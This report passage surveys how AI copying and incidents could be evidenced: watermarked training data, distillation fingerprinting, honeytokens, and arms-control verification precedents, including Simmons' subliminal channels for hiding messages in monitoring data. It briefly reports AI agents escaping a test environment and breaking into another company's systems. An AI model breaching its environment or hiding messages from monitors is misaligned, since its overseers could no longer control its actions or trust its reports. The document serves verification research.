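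### Making the mark easier to learn

A stronger bias is easier to detect, but it also makes the teacher's answers worse. The older method raises the chance of every green token by the same amount, including tokens that make no sense in the sentence. Xu and colleagues use a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student and adjust each token according to

adjustment = *q* × (1 − *L*) for a green token, and −*q* × *L* for any other,

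where *q* is the probability the stand-in gives the token and *L* is the probability it gives all green tokens together. If *L* is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 0.4 gets a boost of 0.2, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.0005. The bias goes mainly to words that the student was likely to use anyway, which it learns more easily.

In the experiments, a teacher with 7 billion weights answered school mathematics problems, and students with 3 billion weights trained on the answers. When the teacher was equally accurate under both methods, the new method gave a p-value of 0.01 and the old one 0.09. The new method also worked when the student came from a different family of models than the stand-in. A p-value of 0.01 is too weak to support an accusation by itself, although the owner could test more text. The mark also weakened as the share of marked answers in the student's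 training data fell. Xu and colleagues expect companies to mark only answers to customers they already suspect, so students are likely to train on a mix of marked and unmarked answers in practice.

The same effect can protect a dataset written by people. *Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TRACE, a system in which the owner has a language model rewrite the dataset while a secret key nudges its choice of words. The owner later asks a suspect model the dataset's questions and uses the key to score its answers. The test uses only points where several words were plausible. Almost any model will write "four" after "two plus two equals", for example, so the key could not have influenced that word.

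TRACE produced some of the strongest results in this field. Its test for marked training data gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁷² for one student model on a medical dataset. A model trained on marked instructions still had a p-value of 10⁻³⁶ after further training on nearly three million unmarked examples. When a model was trained on two datasets marked with different keys, each key detected only its own dataset, so an owner could tell whose data a company had used.

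The results were weaker for Microsoft's Phi-3, with p-values of only 0.05 and 0.03 on two of the four main datasets. Its medical answers also became noticeably less like the reference answers after it trained on the rewritten text. Zhang and colleagues ran 12 tests on models that had not trained on marked data and got no false alarms, but 12 tests are too few to show that false alarms are as rare as one in a hundred.

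| Design | Share of data marked | Models tested | Strength of detection | Access the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect data poisoning | Under 0.005% of tokens | 135 million to 1.4 billion weights | *p* of about 10⁻⁵⁵ for the largest | The 20 likeliest next tokens |
| TRACE | All, with further tests at 50% | 3 to 7 billion weights | *p* from 0.05 to 10⁻¹⁷² | Text answers |
| SIGIL | 0.1 to 10% of documents | None (simulation) | 33 to 78% caught, with 5% false positives | The probabilities of chosen phrases |
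| Antidistillation fingerprinting | All, with further tests on mixtures | 7 billion (teacher), 3 billion (students) | *p* of 0.01, against 0.09 for the older mark | Text answers or token probabilities |

### Tests that plant nothing

Some tests are meant to detect whether a model trained on an ordinary dataset, without anyone having planted a mark in advance. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three leading tests of this kind on 25 models with up to 27 billion weights. Only 201 of 335 results (60 per cent) were correct.

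Each of the three tests failed in a different way. LLM Dataset Inference measures whether suspect text is more familiar to a model than comparable text it was not trained on. It wrongly reported that OLMo 2, whose training data is public, had trained on material from two benchmarks, probably because the two sets of text differed in difficulty or style. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates its own comparison text, but a typical benchmark is too small for it to do this well. It got 12 of 32 results right with benchmark-sized samples and 23 of 32 with far more data. CoDeC checks whether showing a model other examples from a dataset makes it more confident. It could roughly distinguish types of data but often could not tell the part of a benchmark that a model had trained on from the rest.

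The audit covered none of the planted marks, so its 60 per cent figure does not measure how well they work. It does explain their appeal, because the first two tests depend on finding or making text that is just like the suspect text but new to the model. With a planted mark, the random key supplies the comparison, since a model that was not trained on the marked text should not favour one key over another. But nobody has independently audited planted marks as broadly, and each method's developers ran most of the experiments that support it.

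A test that finds nothing can also mislead. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out roughly how many questions an auditor must check for an 80 per cent chance of detecting contamination, with a 5 per cent false-positive rate:

*m* ≈ (2.486 / (*αe*))².

Here *α* is the share of the benchmark that the model saw in training, and *e* is the average gap in test scores between seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations. If *e* is 0.5 and the model saw a tenth of the benchmark, the auditor needs about 2,500 questions. If it saw a hundredth, the auditor needs about 247,000, far more than most benchmarks contain, so a negative result would mean almost nothing. The formula is only a guide, because when Shihab and colleagues tried it on small samples, it failed in all nine cases that met their validity checks. They had to simulate the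 test to get reliable numbers.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

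Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, data attached to the requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners that had seen the same behaviour. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

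The post mentions no planted mark. Anthropic does refer to "behavioral fingerprinting", but this looks for patterns in incoming requests, not a signature in the answers. All the evidence therefore concerns the collection of answers. If Anthropic's account is right, it is good evidence of who took them, but only indirect evidence that they were used to train a particular model. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's description because the post includes no logs they could check. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and cites the campaigns in support of American export controls.

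The post contains no reply from the three companies. The dispute over evidence became more public in July, after American claims that Moonshot had used distillation to build its Kimi K3 model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers cited a lack of evidence and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. On 8 September, an advisory from American agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic had separately attributed campaigns to seven laboratories in China, but that none of these disclosures showed how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI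 accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

A planted mark could have given the two sides something to test. A developer that had marked its answers before the copying began could give the key to a neutral laboratory, which would query the accused company's model. Weinberg suggests placing a sealed record of the marks with a third party before releasing the data. That would make it harder to claim that the accuser had tried thousands of keys afterwards and kept the one that fitted.

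Even a convincing result would have an innocent explanation, much as the BIG-bench string does. People post chatbots' answers all over the web, so a company that collects web pages may train on marked text without opening a fraudulent account. Xu and colleagues' test shows only that a student was trained on some marked text. Account records could show how its developer got that text, so the two kinds of evidence would be much stronger together than either is alone.

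### Decoy files and credentials

Decoys are the oldest of these techniques. In the late 1980s Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, was tracking an intruder who searched for military secrets. As Stoll recounts in *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989), he created bogus files about missile defence. The intruder spent so long reading them that engineers could trace the call to Hanover in West Germany. Months later a stranger in Pittsburgh wrote to ask for documents that only the bogus files mentioned, which showed that the intruder had passed the information on.

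The modern equivalent is the honeytoken, a fake password, file or database record that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The owner gets an alert when someone opens the file or tries the password. Weinberg mentions honeytokens and tracking beacons as ways of identifying attackers, and cites earlier work in which decoys were more believable if they suited the organisation that planted them.

An AI developer could place a decoy among its model weights or internal passwords and receive an alert when anyone touches it. This would work whether the intruder was a foreign spy, a dishonest employee or an AI agent that had left its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The alert could come during the intrusion, when the developer might still prevent a theft, whereas a mark in a model is useful only once someone is using the copy. But an intruder who never touches the decoy won't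 trigger it, and a harmless program that scans every file may trigger a false alert. Only the decoy's owner receives the alert, so a foreign government would learn of it only if the owner disclosed it or the decoy was on the government's own network.

### Which incidents planted data would show

Planted data is best suited to revealing copying. Marked answers could expose distillation, and a secret response might expose stolen weights, because a copied model contains whatever its developer trained into the original. Unlike a hash in a chip's log, the response might still match after the copy is trained a little more. Bouaziz and colleagues tested small models and were not studying theft, so it is still unclear whether a developer could recognise a stolen frontier model this way.

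The developer could run such a test without the consent of the other company or its government, because it marks its own data and then needs only to query the suspect model. This makes the test closer to the air filters of 1986 than any method that depends on an inspector or a declared data centre. Unlike fallout, however, the mark can be read only by someone with the key. Outsiders also cannot query a stolen model that a state runs only inside a closed military network.

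Marked data would reveal a concealed training run only if the run used it and the resulting model became available. The mark would then show where some of the data came from, but not how much computing the run took or whether it broke an agreed limit. In a misuse case, if the police found a watermarked text on a suspect's computer, the watermark might identify the model that wrote it.

Accidents are even harder to detect with planted data. An AI agent that strays into another organisation's systems might touch a decoy there. But an agent can delete its own company's records by mistake, or a medical model can recommend the wrong dose, without copying anything or opening a forbidden file, and planted data would reveal neither error.

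## Traces that states agreed to leave in earlier treaties

A developer can mark its own data without asking any government, but chip logs, compute accounts and telemetry need more cooperation when the chips are abroad, because the host state has to let the evidence leave the country. States have agreed to similar arrangements for explosives, missile tests, nuclear tests and nuclear material. Those agreements covered narrow kinds of evidence, and some lasted only as long as relations between the parties allowed.

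### A chemical in plastic explosives

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. The bombers used a plastic explosive, which gives off so little vapour that airport detectors and dogs could barely detect it. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (2010) describes the international response. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, took up the problem, and a conference in Montreal adopted a convention on 1 March 1991.

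ICAO's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991) requires each member state to stop anyone on its territory from making plastic explosives without a detection agent. The agent is a chemical that makes the explosive easier to smell because it evaporates more readily than the explosive itself. The manufacturer mixes it evenly through the product. If the manufacturer uses DMNB, one of the three permitted agents, it must make up at least 1 per cent of the mass. The member states raised that minimum from 0.1 per cent in 2005. A standing commission of experts reviews the technology, and a change to the list of agents takes effect unless five states object within 90 days. The members can therefore update the mark without negotiating a new treaty.

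Almost anyone can read this trace without a key or the manufacturer's permission. The International Trade Centre's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* notes that commercial vapour detectors, particle detectors and trained dogs can all detect it. The trace shows that a plastic explosive is present, but not who made it.

Governments had good reasons to agree. Every country's airliners were at risk, the chemical reveals nothing about a state's weapons, and the armed forces received generous exemptions:

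- Unmarked explosive may stay inside shells, missiles and other military devices if the state had built it into them before the convention took effect there, or did so within three years afterwards.
- The military and police had 15 years to use up, mark or destroy their other unmarked stocks, while everyone else had three.
- Small amounts for research, forensic work and the training of detection teams may stay unmarked.

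The convention could take effect only once 35 states had joined, including at least five producers of plastic explosives. That took until June 1998. ICAO's list now has 156 parties, 25 of which have declared themselves producers, including the United States, Russia and India. China is not a party, although the convention applies in Hong Kong. Israel and Pakistan signed but never ratified, and Iran and North Korea are not on the list.

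Governments report their own measures to ICAO, but nobody inspects the factories, and any government may leave the convention with 180 days' notice. A more obvious weakness is that the convention requires marking for only one type of explosive. The men who plotted in 2006 to blow up airliners over the Atlantic planned to use homemade liquid explosives, which it does not cover.

### Radio signals from missile tests

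During a test flight, a missile radios its engineers measurements such as its acceleration and when its stages separate. During the Cold War, each superpower listened to the other's telemetry and learned a great deal from it, until the Soviet Union began encrypting much of its own. The SALT II treaty of 1979 banned encryption that would impede verification. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that the treaty did not specify which data the other side needed, so the country running the test decided that for itself.

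The START treaty of 1991 was much stricter. A side testing a missile had to broadcast all its measurements, and could not encrypt them, jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam or store the data in a capsule for later recovery. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (2002) lists further duties. Within 65 days of the test, that side had to hand over tapes of the broadcast, a guide to decoding them, and a record of the missile's acceleration, with at least five values a second and a precision better than a tenth of a metre per second squared. The other side could also buy the playback equipment and have its staff trained on it.

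Only the two governments could read this trace. Each could intercept the other's broadcast and later compare it with the tape. The comparison mattered most for the warhead's re-entry into the atmosphere, when hot, electrically charged gas blocks radio signals and the tester was allowed to record the data on board. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, which reproduces the American government's commentary, explains that the other side could check such a tape because the tester had to broadcast, where possible, what the same vehicle measured before and after the blackout. A forged tape would have had to fit both broadcasts. The tester also had to identify any gaps in a tape and explain them where it could, and the recipient could demand an explanation for others.

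Both sides wanted the flight-test data because START limited throw-weight, the load a missile can carry, and counted warheads by missile type. A missile's acceleration helps reveal its load, and the number of times it releases a warhead, or simulates releasing one, shows how many it might carry. Both countries were testing missiles, so each gave up some secrecy and got similar information in return. Each could still encrypt data from a missile's front section after it had separated, on up to two flights a year of a single current type and on flights of retired types.

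This balance had gone by 2010, when the two countries negotiated New START. Russia was developing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones, so Russia argued that it would reveal far more than it learned. The two sides agreed to exchange data from an equal number of launches, up to five each a year. The treaty's annex, as published by the U.S. Department of Defense, let the testing side choose which launches to share data from and conceal the data from all others by any method. The annex also excluded data from re-entry vehicles. In 2012 the parties exchanged data on one launch each, under the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012).

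Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, said that the United States did not need telemetry to verify the new treaty, which no longer limited throw-weight. The exchange of telemetry had become mainly a gesture of openness, which probably made it easier both to agree to and to give up.

The telemetry exchange under New START lasted about 12 years. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in breach of the treaty, partly because Russia would not allow inspections, and in February President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues in a fact sheet (2017, updated in 2024) that the suspension merely confirmed what Russia was already doing. The United States responded by withholding its own telemetry, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Inside Defense reports that the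 State Department disclosed this in a statement on 1 June.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending each side's promise under the treaty not to interfere with the satellites, radars and listening posts that the other uses to check on it. But the Congressional Research Service observed in 2011 that data collected under the earlier START treaty would stay useful for as long as the same missiles remained in service.

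### Seismic stations that the host could read

A small underground nuclear explosion is hard to distinguish from an earthquake from thousands of kilometres away. Seismic stations inside the country being monitored receive a stronger signal. Chael, in *Seismic verification studies at Sandia*, gives this as the main advantage of recording within about 2,000 kilometres of the source.

In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year, as part of a ban on all nuclear tests. The Americans wanted more stations and eight to ten inspections, a figure they later reduced to seven. The Soviet Union had accepted foreign instruments on its territory in principle, but the two sides could not agree on the number of inspections, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

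Talks resumed in the late 1970s. In less than 18 months, Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, built an unattended station for monitoring tests from inside another country. The Soviet Union agreed in principle to accept ten such stations but demanded ten on British territory as well. Britain, the third party to the talks, refused. The talks ended in 1980 without a treaty.

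Americans running a seismic station in the Soviet Union would have feared that Soviet technicians might replace the record of an explosion with a record of quiet ground. The Soviets would have feared that the sealed equipment was also sending military secrets to the United States. Ordinary encryption would have reassured the Americans but alarmed the Soviets, who could not have read what the station was sending.

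Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, spent years on this problem. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes a solution called authentication without secrecy. It uses a pair of keys, one to encrypt messages and the other to decrypt them:

1. The station adds an agreed pattern to each measurement, for example 16 zeros after a reading of 48 binary digits (bits).
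2. It encrypts the resulting 64 bits with a secret key that the host does not have.
3. The host already has the decryption key. Before it lets the message leave the country, it decrypts it and checks that it contains only the reading.
4. The monitoring side decrypts the same message and looks for the 16 zeros.

The host can read everything but can't write a convincing message of its own. If it sent 64 random bits, the chance of them decrypting to a message ending in 16 zeros would be 2⁴⁸/2⁶⁴, or 1 in 65,536. A longer pattern would make a successful guess less likely.

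Simmons then found a serious flaw. Suppose the station secretly has two encryption keys instead of one, and a message encrypted with either key decrypts to the same reading. The host decrypts the message, finds an ordinary seismic measurement and lets it through. The monitoring side knows both keys and can work out which one the station used. The choice of key therefore conveys one extra bit, say 0 for the first key and 1 for the second, which the host can miss even though it reads the whole message. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

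Digital signatures can hide far more, because one message has an enormous number of valid signatures. In a scheme that Simmons analysed, the signature on a message *m* consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*, which satisfy

*m* = *ux* + *ry*

when both sides are divided by a fixed number and only the remainders are compared. Here *u* is the signer's secret key, and *r* is a number that the signer is supposed to choose at random and that determines *x*. If the sender uses a hidden message as *r*, the signature is still valid. Anyone who knows *u* can solve the equation for *r* and read the hidden message, which can be as long as the open one. Without *u*, proving that a hidden message exists is about as hard as breaking the signature scheme.

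A host state has reason to worry about even a very short hidden message. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, traces the discovery of these channels to a plan that the United States, as host, considered in 1978. The plan would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Ten bits can identify any one of 1,000 silos, so a few bits hidden in each signature could have revealed the locations the plan was meant to protect. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) mentions a reader who doubts this history and suspects that Simmons confused the Minuteman with another missile, the MX, though the mathematical problem is the same for both.

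By 1988 Simmons believed that a full solution was available. His *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) proposes linking several authentication systems, one from each party, so that each party has to trust only the system it supplied. None of the data are secret, and nobody can forge a message undetected unless all the parties collude. The proposal assumes that the sensor's readings are genuine and addresses only later tampering with the data. Other cryptographers continued to treat hidden messages as an open problem and looked for systems that provably prevent them.

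AI monitoring equipment would raise the same concern. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway uses jointly chosen random numbers, which are meant to remove the kind of free choice that Simmons showed a sender could exploit. A signed chip log would need similar protection if the chip's designer and its owner were in rival countries.

A worldwide network built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 now includes many stations of the kind the superpowers argued over. The treaty is not yet in force, but the network sends its data to a centre in Vienna, which shares them with member states. In August 2019 an explosion at a missile test range in northern Russia released radiation. Within days, several of the network's Russian stations that measure airborne radioactivity stopped sending data. Their operators reported communication problems, and a Russian official said that sending the data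 was voluntary. Outsiders could see that the data had stopped, but they could not tell from this whether someone had switched the stations off.

### Seals, cameras and the gap in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its inspectors can't stay at every site, so they leave seals and cameras behind. The traditional seal is a loop of wire whose ends meet inside a small metal cap. Before the agency issues a cap, staff photograph the unique scratches inside it. An inspector threads the wire through the lid of a container and removes the seal months later. Staff at headquarters in Vienna then compare the scratches with the photograph. The cameras sit in tamper-evident cases, take pictures at set intervals and sign each image digitally.

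Normally only the IAEA sees the images, and other governments learn its conclusions from its reports. States accept the equipment because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to put their nuclear material under safeguards, and because sealing a storeroom avoids much of the work of recounting its contents. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises have no such duty, although they have volunteered some civilian sites.

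Under its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, Iran accepted extra monitoring, including cameras in the workshops that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021, after the United States had left the deal and restored sanctions, Iran let the cameras keep recording but said it would hold the recordings and release them only if the sanctions were lifted. For more than a year, a record of centrifuge production existed that nobody outside Iran could see.

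In June 2022 the IAEA's governing board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 cameras. It left in place about 40 others, which it had to accept under its basic safeguards agreement. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, warned that after three or four weeks inspectors would no longer be able to reconstruct what had happened in the meantime.

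Outsiders knew within a day or so that Iran had removed the cameras, and they could see why it had chosen that moment. They knew much less about what happened in the workshops afterward. Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants and could measure the uranium there, but the agency later reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the production and stock of centrifuges. Iran might have made hundreds of extra machines and stored them elsewhere, or it might have made none. Even if the cameras had returned, inspectors would have had to rely on Iran's own figures to fill the gap. A missing record can justify suspicion and diplomatic pressure, but it is not evidence of any particular act.

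### What made the traces acceptable, and how long they lasted

| Trace | Cost to the host | Secrets exposed | Reciprocity | Could the host withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical in plastic explosives | A cheap additive, and old stocks to replace | Almost none | The same duty for every member | Yes, with 180 days' notice, but explosive already marked stays marked |
| Missile telemetry | Tapes, equipment and less secrecy in testing | Some of the missile's performance | Equal on paper, but less so once Russia was testing more new missiles | Yes, and both sides did |
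| Seismic stations of 1962 and the 1970s | Foreign equipment on its soil | Few if the host can read all the data, more if messages are hidden | Disputed, especially by Britain | The stations never went in |
| IAEA seals and cameras | Inspectors' visits and some disruption | Activity inside nuclear sites | Little, because the nuclear powers are largely exempt | Yes, as Iran showed |

Money was not the main obstacle in any of these cases. Of the three agreements that created duties from scratch, the explosives convention attracted by far the most members and exposed the fewest secrets. The telemetry exchange shrank when one side began to learn less than it revealed. IAEA monitoring is a partial exception because most states have accepted unequal duties, but they did so as part of a larger bargain over nuclear weapons and civilian nuclear technology.

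The traces also differ in how easily a state can withdraw them. A government can stop a flow of data in a day, as Iran did with its cameras, but it can't remove a chemical from explosive it has already sold or take back a tape that the other side has copied. For AI, this favours traces that leave the host's control early. A hash that a verifier already holds, or a mark that a rival's model has already learned, would remain useful after a state left an agreement, while a detailed log on the prover's own premises might never reach anyone.

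### Where the comparison with AI fails

Explosives and missiles are much easier to define and count than computation. The Montreal convention defines a plastic explosive by its ingredients, its vapour pressure and whether someone can mould it at room temperature. No similar test can identify a dangerous computation, because the same chips can do both forbidden and harmless work.

Verifiers would also have far more to check with AI. New START covered at most five launches a year on each side, and specialists could study every tape. A single large AI site supplies millions of chip-hours a month, so a verifier could examine only a sample.

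A missile launch is also hard to hide because satellites and radars detect it, so if a tape doesn't arrive, the other side knows which test it is missing. With an AI incident, the missing entry might have been the only sign that anything happened. Seismic stations come closer to what AI incidents require, because they record any strong shock, even an undeclared one. But a stolen model or a runaway agent produces no physical shock for them to record.

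The missiles belonged to the two governments that signed the treaty, so each could decide which of its own secrets to reveal. But most advanced AI chips belong to companies, and their logs may contain the private business of customers in dozens of countries.

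## Whether states would accept such traces for AI

Whether a state would accept traces depends largely on who installs them and who can read them. Discussions of AI verification often fail to distinguish three arrangements that differ on both points. A chip-exporting country can make tracking a condition of sale, a government can require records from companies on its territory, or rival states can agree to read traces in each other's facilities.

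| Arrangement | Who can read the trace | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed by the exporter | The chipmaker and the exporter's government | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement for specialist cloud companies outside the United States, announced without a start date |
| Required at home | The company and its own government | Laws on log-keeping and incident reports in the European Union, California and China |
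| Readable by rivals | Each side, in the other's facilities | Designs and laboratory experiments |

No rival states have agreed to read AI traces in each other's facilities, although most of the verification research assumes that they will. Existing arrangements are poor evidence of whether they would. A cloud company in Malaysia that installs Nvidia's program has few other places to buy such chips, whereas China could refuse a foreign sensor and keep its data centres running. Nvidia's requirement also exempts American companies, so the program would have recorded nothing about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

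### China's response to chip tracking

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips, and that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any.

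After Nvidia's denial, *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked the company for "convincing security proofs", and in August news organisations reported that officials were discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20. The regulator published no technical evidence, and it may have had a commercial motive, since the government wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Still, the episode is the best available evidence of how China reacts to tracking by an exporter. The Chip Security Act, then only a bill, was enough to cast suspicion on chips that Nvidia had already sold.

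Early Chinese coverage of the November 2026 requirement was calmer. A technology-press article on the portal Phoenix (凤凰网), *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), described the requirement neutrally the next day. It cautioned readers that Fleet Intelligence is not a GPS locator inside the chip or a remote shutdown system. One trade article does not establish the government's view. Beijing may find it awkward to object publicly to a measure against smuggling.

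The fears behind the 2025 summons are reasonable even if the accusation was wrong. Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia the power use and utilisation of every monitored chip, which could show when a country's data centres are unusually busy. Martin reports that Nvidia announced the requirement and a new team for national security and global intelligence on the same day. A foreign government could well ask what that team will do with the data.

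Even if Nvidia's denial is true of today's chips, it doesn't guarantee that a later update won't allow remote disablement. The program that customers install can't change anything on the machine, but an Nvidia chip accepts firmware that Nvidia has signed. A monitoring device from any other foreign manufacturer would raise the same worry, along with the risk Simmons found in the seismic stations, that the device could send hidden messages.

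### American reluctance

The United States has so far shown little interest in letting rivals look into its laboratories. After the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He added that the United States rejects any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The American government has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

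A reciprocal agreement would require the United States to allow equipment approved, and perhaps built, by Chinese experts into the data centres of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. American agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying these firms' models, so the agencies would probably see the equipment as another way to steal the models. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, count such accusations among the obstacles to cooperation, though the experts they cite see room for it in cybersecurity and crisis management.

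Even American companies hesitate to examine one another. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, having done something similar in 2025. If they could not complete an agreement about models that any customer can use, it seems unlikely that a Chinese inspector will get access to unreleased ones soon. However, treaties sometimes compel companies to do what they won't do voluntarily. The American chemical industry, for example, accepted international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

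### What governments promised in 2026

The evidence for acceptance comes mainly from diplomacy between September and November 2026. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, where the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days and ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

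The two governments published short lists of what they had agreed. Item seven of Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) establishes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's version is nearly the same, but instead of "AI" it uses "super intelligence", a term that it says both leaders agreed to use. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, and neither list mentions logs, sensors, inspections or any other technical trace.

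Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Beforehand, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to Voice of America, so there is no text that could commit either side to a trace. A foreign observer who saw only the result of a military decision would have no obvious way to tell whether a person had made it.

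Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The developers' participation is useful because they hold most of the records. But the reported terms include no technical trace, so a signatory has to notice an incident and decide to send an alert.

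On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. This proposal comes closest to requiring technical traces, because an independent overseer would need evidence from sources other than the companies and governments concerned. However, as reported, it is a non-binding request and does not specify a method.

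These commitments suggest that Washington and Beijing each now think they should tell the other about a serious AI incident, but they are weak evidence that either would accept a trace. A government gives up almost no secrecy by agreeing to an alert channel, because it decides after the incident whether to say anything and what to say, whereas a trace would take away part of that choice.

### Chinese views on verification

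Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In September 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, joined other Chinese and Western experts in Venice in calling for research into techniques that would let states verify safety claims made by developers and potentially by other states. In July 2025 participants at a Shanghai meeting organised by the same group called for international "red lines" with which others could verify compliance.

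Official Chinese statements are more general and do not offer to admit foreign instruments. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for respecting national sovereignty and opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". In Washington, Xi said that China and the United States had even more reason to cooperate on AI while they competed, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026).

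China's official position is consistent with rejecting tracking by an exporter but accepting verification by agreement. China objects to rules that the United States imposes alone, and the scientists' proposals would apply to everyone. The H20 dispute therefore does not prove that China would reject a reciprocal scheme that its own engineers had helped design. However, the Venice signatories do not necessarily speak for the Ministry of State Security.

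### Monitors that both sides could trust

Designers of verification schemes have considered the fear of foreign equipment at length. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third report on the FlexHEG device, doubt that governments could simply adopt the security features of existing commercial chips. Manufacturers rush those chips to market and design them to resist weaker attackers than a hostile state, and buyers can rarely judge how secure the chips are. The features may also be so closely tied to one company's other products that no other manufacturer could copy them.

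Aarne and Petrie therefore favour open-source designs, which anybody can inspect. They cite OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open projects for the security hardware in chips, and seL4, a small operating-system core that engineers have mathematically proved correct. But a government that studies a published design may still distrust it for years, rightly or wrongly. People long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in two published American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. The agency's changes to DES's internal tables turned out to strengthen it against an attack that was then secret, although its key was too short. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strongly supported the suspicion about Dual_EC_DRBG.

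Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to reduce such suspicion:

- Experts from rival countries design the device together from scratch and justify every choice to one another, which makes it harder to slip in a deliberate flaw.
- Each bloc makes its own guarantee processor (the chip that monitors the AI chip), and the device locks if their outputs differ.
- Each bloc makes an enclosure, and one fits inside the other.
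- Each bloc makes the enclosures for the other's chips, so that it has every reason to make them hard to open.

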